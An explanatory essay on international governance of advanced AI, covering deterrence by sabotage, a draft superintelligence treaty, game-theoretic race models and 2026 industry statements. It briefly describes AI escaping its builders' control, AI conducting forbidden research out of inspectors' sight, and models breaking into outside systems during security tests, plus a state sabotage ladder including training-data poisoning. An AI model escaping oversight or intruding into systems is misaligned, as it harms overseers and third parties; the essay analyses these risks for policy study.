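Creating a world government may be impossible for now. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, explains why the usual ways of forming a state no longer work. In the past, one group conquered its neighbours, or several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons have made it easier for countries to destroy one another but much harder for them to conquer one another. The world also has no outside enemy, as Burnham had already observed. Climate change threatens everyone, but Deudney doubts that it can unite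 countries as an outside enemy would, because it is largely an unintended effect of what everyone does.

### One dominant power

Advanced AI might again make it possible to establish global governance by conquest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Its AI might let it strike first without suffering retaliation, by locating every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher or by designing a defence that no missile could get through. The country could then impose rules on AI, biology or anything else without its rivals' consent.

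Such a power could protect humanity from much the same dangers as a world state, if it chose to, but gaining that position would be difficult. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would act before the project succeeded. The United States itself seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Bertrand Russell once argued that the world needed a global government immediately and that the only way to get it was a war against the Soviet Union.

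When one country is about to become unbeatable, its rivals have a strong reason to attack while they still can, so an attempt to end the danger of war between great powers could cause such a war.

### States that bind one another

Deudney wants to end anarchy among states without giving anyone a monopoly of force. He shares the fear that a world state could become a despotism nobody could check. As Craig summarizes Deudney's argument, a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the armies and concentrated command that make national governments dangerous. It could consist of limits that states place on one another.

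Deudney builds the design from three practices: states keep fewer weapons ready for use, slow down the steps that lead to their use, and divide control over those steps among separate authorities. For example, he proposes that a global agency hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release it only under agreed conditions. A president could then not launch within minutes of a false alarm. The rival government would know this, so it would have less reason to strike first out of fear. If a real attack met the agreed conditions, the victim could still retaliate, so deterrence would survive.

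Deudney points out that most nuclear arms control has dealt with missiles, bombers and where states may put them, and hardly at all with the warheads. He therefore thinks a ban on all ballistic missiles deserves more attention. Such a ban would slow a nuclear attack, which supporters call "lengthening the fuse". A ballistic missile can reach any place on Earth in less than an hour, whereas a bomber takes much longer and its crew can turn back.

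A government that kept its warheads and engineers could eventually build a launch system that did not need the agency's code, so the restraints would give other governments warning but not complete safety. Deudney's historical example is also discouraging. The American Union of 1787 to 1861, whose central government had no monopoly of force, ended in civil war.

Craig thinks rivals would reject this design for the same reason they would reject a world state. He expects the United States and its allies to run the agencies, so Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did when Washington proposed an atomic agency in 1946. Craig adds that no powerful supranational body for arms control emerged during or after the Cold War. Deudney himself is pessimistic. He used to think the shock of a nuclear attack would persuade states to accept such restraints, but in the 2016 interview he feared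 that it might instead set off more arms racing and attacks.

Even if states agreed to it, mutual restraint would work only for dangerous technologies that a few governments own and that can be locked. It would do little about homemade pathogens or carbon emissions. Data centres, however, may be lockable. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters of AI chips, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. They leave the switches out of their draft, but such switches would apply Deudney's principle to AI without a world government.

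### Agencies, treaties and overlapping regimes

An international agency could own a dangerous material or license its use, as the 1946 plan proposed for uranium. States would keep their armies and appoint the agency's board. The closest proposal for AI is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which an international consortium would lead the development of advanced systems. Policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium by recording who has them and stopping smugglers.

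Such an agency can work only if the dangerous technology depends on something scarce that the agency can monitor. Uranium enrichment and advanced chip manufacturing both require rare equipment, so an agency could watch a small number of sites. It would have nothing to license if anyone could make a bomb from glass and a battery. In biology, the obvious thing to control is the supply of made-to-order DNA, but germs copy themselves, so one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. An agency would also be useless against a government that already had a stockpile and refused to hand it over.

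States give up less under treaties with inspection, because each member keeps its own materials and lets the others check them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Members decide together what to limit, and most such treaties let them leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty, which cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1991. Treaties can reduce the danger of war between a few states if inspectors can count their weapons, but they offer little protection from a technology that spreads faster than diplomats can negotiate, or from people their own government cannot control.

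States can also govern dangerous technologies without a central body. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used the word "polycentric" for systems in which many independent centres of decision overlap. She argued that people should not wait for one global treaty on climate change, because cities, regions and firms can act by themselves, learn from one another and build trust. A patchwork of this kind already governs nuclear weapons. Suppliers coordinate their exports, whole regions have declared themselves free of nuclear weapons, and separate treaties cover tests, space and Antarctica. Scientists can add their own rules. A 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, led to voluntary limits on experiments with recombinant DNA.

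Overlapping regimes are easy to start, since nobody has to give up much, and if one body fails, the others remain in place. They suit dangers that build up gradually, such as climate change, because every tonne of carbon dioxide a city avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other cities do. But if a single laboratory could cause human extinction, careful rules in most places would not be enough.

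### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) want states to deter one another from building superintelligence, much as nuclear powers deter attacks. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A country that races ahead endangers everyone else if it loses control of its AI, and can dominate them if it keeps control. Either way, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to try.

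One proposed ladder of escalation begins with spying to learn what a rival is doing. Hackers or bribed insiders then spoil the training data or quietly degrade the AI, so that it turns out worse than its developers expected. If that fails, the attackers openly disrupt the data centre's cooling or power supply. Finally, they might bomb the data centre or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

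Data centres would be difficult to defend. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in.

This standoff doesn't require a treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to stay stable on its own. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences to preserve deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should likewise agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors so that nobody mistakenly bombs a data centre that only runs ordinary chatbots. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to give rivals a reason to accept inspection.

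*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how better surveillance and computer security might make quiet sabotage impossible, leaving missile strikes as the only threat. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and attacking a nuclear power.

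None of the historical examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* shows that two great powers at peace could repeatedly damage each other's most valuable projects without starting a war. The paper cites Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, though North Korea still built a bomb.

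Sabotage must also work nearly every time. If it stopped nine in ten attempts to build superintelligence, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts by countries would succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the strategic situation. Companies have kept building much more capable systems since then. Either governments do not yet regard these projects as bids for dominance, or the threat is not deterring anyone.

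MAIM deals with one danger, a race between a few powerful states. Hendrycks and colleagues think that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so they add controls on chips and measures to prevent the theft and misuse of AI models. Threatening sabotage also wouldn't help with climate change, and bombing a laboratory that held a deadly germ might release the germ.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

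Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues' draft does not depend on certainty about this, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They want to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, potentially for decades.

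A pause by one country would not be enough. By one estimate, a pause by the United States would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. One proposal is therefore for the United States and China to lead a coalition that every other country can join.

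These two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would set detailed rules and coordinate inspectors, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

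The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will have that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each FLOP is a single step of arithmetic.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
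| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit on training is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation as it would permit (about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using models that already existed.

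A limit on training is useful only if governments know where the chips are. The draft would require members, within 120 days, to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility they had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, while inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help show what the chips were being used for.

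Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so breaking the upper limit in secret with a small cluster would be impractical, though not impossible. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

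### Restrictions on research

The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on some kinds of research. Members would prohibit work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also prohibit designing more efficient AI chips and developing methods for spreading training across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

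Scher and colleagues think that such bans are normally a bad idea but that limits on computing power would soon fail without one. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> four years later, and a cluster of 16 H100s could train it in nine days. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same reduction would take two and a half years. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters and eventually for home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind modern language models reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

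Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. AI research would be harder to contain, because much of the knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that few people are involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred are critical. Under their draft, each country would keep in touch with such researchers, monitor their employment and punish violations. But a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and the draft has no reliable way to find those people.

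### Non-members, stages and an end

Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. They could rent chips in member countries under supervision, though the coalition could withdraw this access. If any country, member or not, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use these actions to annex territory or change a regime. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

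A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain a possible target after leaving.

The treaty therefore depends on much the same threat as MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt as "toothless" because states would cheat without the threat of force, and Scher and colleagues write that threat into their treaty. The practical difference is that under a treaty, states would know in advance what they may build, and inspectors could visit before anyone considers attacking.

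Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they sketch one possible path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They would then set up secure communication lines, tell each other once a year about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before the full agreement came into force. The coalition would use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.

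The agreement would have no expiry date. The conditions for lifting it might include a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also require strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to build the first such system. These are all matters of judgment, and the Council would have to agree unanimously to relax the rules, so the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

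### How the draft could fail

Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and members with secret state projects as two kinds of violator. Leaders who suspected such a project might decide it was safer to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first.

A member could also cheat openly. The draft leaves existing chips in use, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than three hours. Superintelligence would presumably take far more computation, but other countries might have little time to respond. Destroying all the chips could give them a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of AI.

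Technical change could also weaken the limits. Developers might get better results without new training by letting an existing AI compute for longer on each problem. Existing systems might also do the forbidden research themselves, which would be much harder for inspectors to detect than training. Scher and colleagues thought the systems of August 2025 were probably not capable enough for this to make much difference. AI has since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a coalition that started now would face a harder task.

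The voting rules create another weakness. The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. If one of them cheated, the other would still have its own intelligence services and the right to take Protective Actions, but little recourse except force. The design would constrain everyone else much more effectively. Smaller members would have to accept amendments they had no vote on, which could make them reluctant to join.

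The agreement would directly address only the danger its authors consider most serious. It would also slow the development of AI that could help terrorists design germs or help a state find enemy submarines. But it would not remove any nuclear weapons or stop anyone from making germs without AI.

### A lighter body for AI

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less demanding institution in 2023. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI, check whether each country enforced them, and certify those that did. National governments would regulate companies themselves. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries AI chips. The proposal resembles the international system for aviation safety, in which countries audit one another's regulators through a shared organization.

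This would be much easier to set up than the coalition Scher and colleagues want. It would need no ban on research and no threat of military strikes, and willing countries could begin before the United States and China had settled their differences. It could reduce the harm from careless companies and make it harder for terrorists to misuse AI. But it would not restrict military projects, and any country could build more powerful AI as long as its companies met the standards.

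That is enough only if someone can write standards that make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reject such regulation because nobody, including an international standards body, yet knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values. If they are right, a certified company could cause extinction just as easily as an uncertified one. But if ordinary testing and regulation can keep advanced AI under control, their treaty would give up decades of benefits for little extra safety.

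## Why does competition make restraint hard?

Under a treaty on superintelligence, each government would give up a project that a rival might then finish in secret. Even governments that want only safety can struggle to accept that risk, because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. The steps a state takes to protect itself often threaten other states, which arm in response and leave everyone less safe. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain that the problem is especially bad when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. An AI that finds weaknesses in a country's own power grid could also find them in a rival's. The rival cannot be sure which use the government intends, so it builds a similar system, which then threatens the first government.

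Whether two such rivals can stop depends on what each expects to gain by racing and how likely it thinks a disaster is.

### One race, three games

Suppose two states can each restrain their AI programmes or race to build superintelligence first. If both restrain, each gains 6 from slower progress. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so it gains 5 on average. But racing can cause a disaster that wipes out the prize and makes each state lose 100. The probability of disaster is *q* if one state races and 2*q* if both do.

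When *q* is 1%, a state that races alone has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100, so it can expect 8.9. The other results follow in the same way:

| *q* | Both restrain | You race, the other restrains | You restrain, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 8.9 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 4% | 6 | 5.6 | −4 | −3.4 |
| 5% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −5.5 |

At 1%, racing is better whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 8.9 instead of 6 if the other restrains, and 2.9 instead of −1 if the other races. So both race and get 2.9 each, though they could have had 6 each by both restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both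 would do better if both kept silent. A promise to restrain would not help the two states, because each would gain by breaking it.

At 4%, the two states are in an assurance game, in which each does best by matching the other. Each government prefers to restrain if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. With these numbers, a government should restrain if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. The security dilemma arises because neither government can see what the other is doing, so the two may still race even though both prefer restraint.

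At 5%, restraint is better for each state whatever the other does, so neither government needs a treaty to hold back. If its rival races, racing too would give a state a chance at the prize, but the extra danger would outweigh that chance.

In this example, the prisoner's dilemma ends when the estimated risk reaches about 3.6%, and restraint becomes the better choice in all cases at about 4.5%. Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how large they believe the danger is, and their estimates could differ between 3% and 5% even if the laboratories, chips and rivalries were identical. If one government believes the risk is 1% and the other believes it is 5%, the first will race and the second will hold back, whatever the true figure is. Diplomats who wanted an agreement would first have to convince the first government that the risk is higher than it believes.

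Real estimates are much further apart than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### When a larger danger does not deter

In the invented example, restraint gets easier as the danger grows, but only because a second racer adds to the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that it doesn't. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of coming first, which is below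 one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival then brings an extra 0.25 × 8 = 2, so mutual caution can last only if each country puts the harm from the danger, *c*, above 2. However great that harm is, a country whose rival is already accelerating will want to accelerate too, because it bears the full harm either way and accelerating raises its chance of winning from 25% to 50%.

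Tan (2025) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the prospect of a larger catastrophe does not slow it. The catastrophe would harm the country that deploys first and the one that waits equally, so the harm cancels out when a country compares the two choices. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy an AI even though they expect a net loss from doing so. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way would not deter anyone, because the prize for coming first would remain.

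The same thing happens in the invented example if the chance of disaster is the same for one racer as for two. Once the other state is racing, joining gives a state an even chance of winning the prize and adds no danger, so it is worth joining unless disaster is certain. The key difference between these models is therefore whether joining a race makes it more dangerous. If any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a second project might do little except bring the disaster forward. If the danger comes from haste, or each project has its own chance of going wrong, a second racer adds considerable danger and has a selfish reason to stay out. Tan also assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. A country that expected to live tolerably well after coming second would have less reason to gamble.

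Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. Governments could make the winner share the prize, or make developers liable for the harm they cause, up to twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the fear of paying for a smaller disaster would also make them more careful about extinction. Liability could work on companies within a country, but no court today could collect such a sum from a great power.

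Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. If neither knows which round will be the last, each can cooperate as long as the other does and punish any betrayal by racing from then on. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI weakens this threat because the game ends when somebody builds it, so a country that wins by cheating may never face the punishment. When the prize outweighs the danger, two countries can keep to a cautious pace only if caution benefits them more in the meantime than breaking away would, and the necessary margin grows as AGI gets closer. By their formula, the margin is nine times as large when the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 50% as when it is 10%. An agreement would thus be easiest to sustain while AGI still seems distant, when governments are least worried about it.

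### How rivals trade safety for speed

The models above give each side two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *μ* is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by reducing safety. If *μ* is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

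A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk.

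Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases. When *μ* is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

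Halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about either team's capability removes the risk entirely, because neither gains enough from winning to justify cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

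Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. A leading team that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front, while a team that doesn't know where anyone stands has less reason to do so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that keeping progress private could sometimes be safer, though they acknowledge that secrecy would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

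On their scale, a disaster can never be worse for a team than its worst enemy's victory, though most governments would presumably prefer defeat to human extinction. This limit may make racing look more attractive than it is. Roussel and colleagues remove the limit. They measure the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, *C*, against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. In their model, a state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

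Suppose two states are level and the winner takes everything. Let *C* be how bad extinction is relative to how good victory is. Under the model's main settings, racing is the only stable outcome when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, where each should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. The thresholds can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if uncertainty about the technology makes a burst of speed less likely to decide the race. A government that regarded extinction as ten times as bad as victory is good would have no reason to race under either set of thresholds.

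An uneven race can be less stable. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning when both go at the same pace, it should pause for any *C* above about 1.4. But the laggard should keep racing unless *C* is above about 3.6, because it could catch up while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". They believe governments are coming to see losing control as worse, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that the political leaders who would have to choose now put *C* above any particular threshold.

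### When it helps to see what a rival is doing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) qualifies the warning about knowledge. In its model, two companies can change speed at any moment and react to each other, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, below the companies' top speed of 1. When the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

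The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both companies raced. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would earn more by breaking away. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at all times is no longer stable, and the companies can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Between those values, either racing or a safe pace can last. With *g* = 0.5 (safety research advancing at half the top speed), *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

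Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9. Two companies that start level would each earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profit by pacing together, but only 0.34 by racing. If one company will never slow down, however, the other earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing. Neither can reach the safe, more profitable pace by slowing down alone. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier, but a race is still possible even when safety research nearly keeps up with the companies' top speed.

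The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A company that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company can use the delay to race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, it has a lead that the rival cannot undo. At a high hazard, the delay makes no difference. In the middle range, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 while keeping the other quantities the same makes the longest delay at which pacing can last about seven times shorter. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their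 internal progress.

The two models disagree about whether knowing a rival's progress makes teams less safe. In the older model, teams choose their level of safety once, so seeing a rival close behind gives them a reason to cut corners. In the newer model, teams can respond to what they see, so each can punish the other for cheating, which gives both a reason not to cheat. AI companies and governments do change course as they watch each other, so the newer model is closer to their situation. The older model's warning still applies to rivals who have no agreement to enforce, because news that a competitor is close may only make them hurry.

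### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build ASI will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that the race would then pose three threats to the country that started it.

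A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was complete, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. China would lack that reason only if it did not understand what ASI meant, could not see the American project, or thought it might win the race itself. If China did not understand, there would be no race. So large a project would be very hard to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Tight security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

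The winner might also lose control of the system it had built. A system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it if it escaped control. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive lead, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and that speed would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

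Even if the United States won the race and kept control of the system, it could lose the democracy it had raced to protect. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far easier, and that a project developed quickly and in secret would give voters no chance to decide what limits to set.

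Katzke and Futerman conclude that artificial superintelligence (ASI) presents an assurance game, or "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will cooperate to prefer cooperating itself, because cooperating gains it 8 if the rival does the same and loses it only 1 if the rival races. They therefore think that imperfect ways of checking an agreement could be enough.

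Another of their examples suggests that the real payoffs might be less favourable. Suppose American leaders believe that building ASI carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which they regard as just as bad as losing control. They will then build it themselves, and an agreement would change their minds only if it were reliable enough to bring the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%.

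The argument is strong against someone who believes superintelligence will bring total military dominance, but weaker against a government that expects AI to bring large but ordinary gains in wealth and military power. Such a government has less to fear from war or a coup, and may keep increasing its AI's capabilities without deciding to race for superintelligence.

### What AI companies said in 2026

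For much of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that they were caught in a race and wanted a way out. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post in favour of having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It did not promise to slow down alone. In the post, as quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026), Anthropic feared that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Its conditions, according to Quartz (2026), were that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stop under the same terms, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought cheating would be very tempting, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than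 missile silos" and whoever carried on could take the lead. It promised only to study the problem with others and help build the systems that a credible pause would need.

By contrast, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in a report published the day before that democratic governments should decide the rules and safeguards instead of "private companies acting alone". The Philadelphia Inquirer also quotes this report.

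On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement had over 1,200 signatures the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and later reached 1,386.

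The statement committed nobody to slowing down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported it, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it left the current pace alone and only asked for preparations for later coordination. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

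That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The disclosures strengthened the case for caution. But the same summer, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, matched the leading models, and its developer let anyone download and modify it, so a pause by a few American companies would now leave more competitors free to continue.

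In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the company had in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was calling for slower progress, not a halt, and expected that progress would "still seem fast". Two years earlier, Katzke and Futerman had quoted him as wanting a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". In the new essay he still worried that if careful developers built nothing, AI could end up in the hands of authoritarian powers. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were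 still pushing for acceleration.

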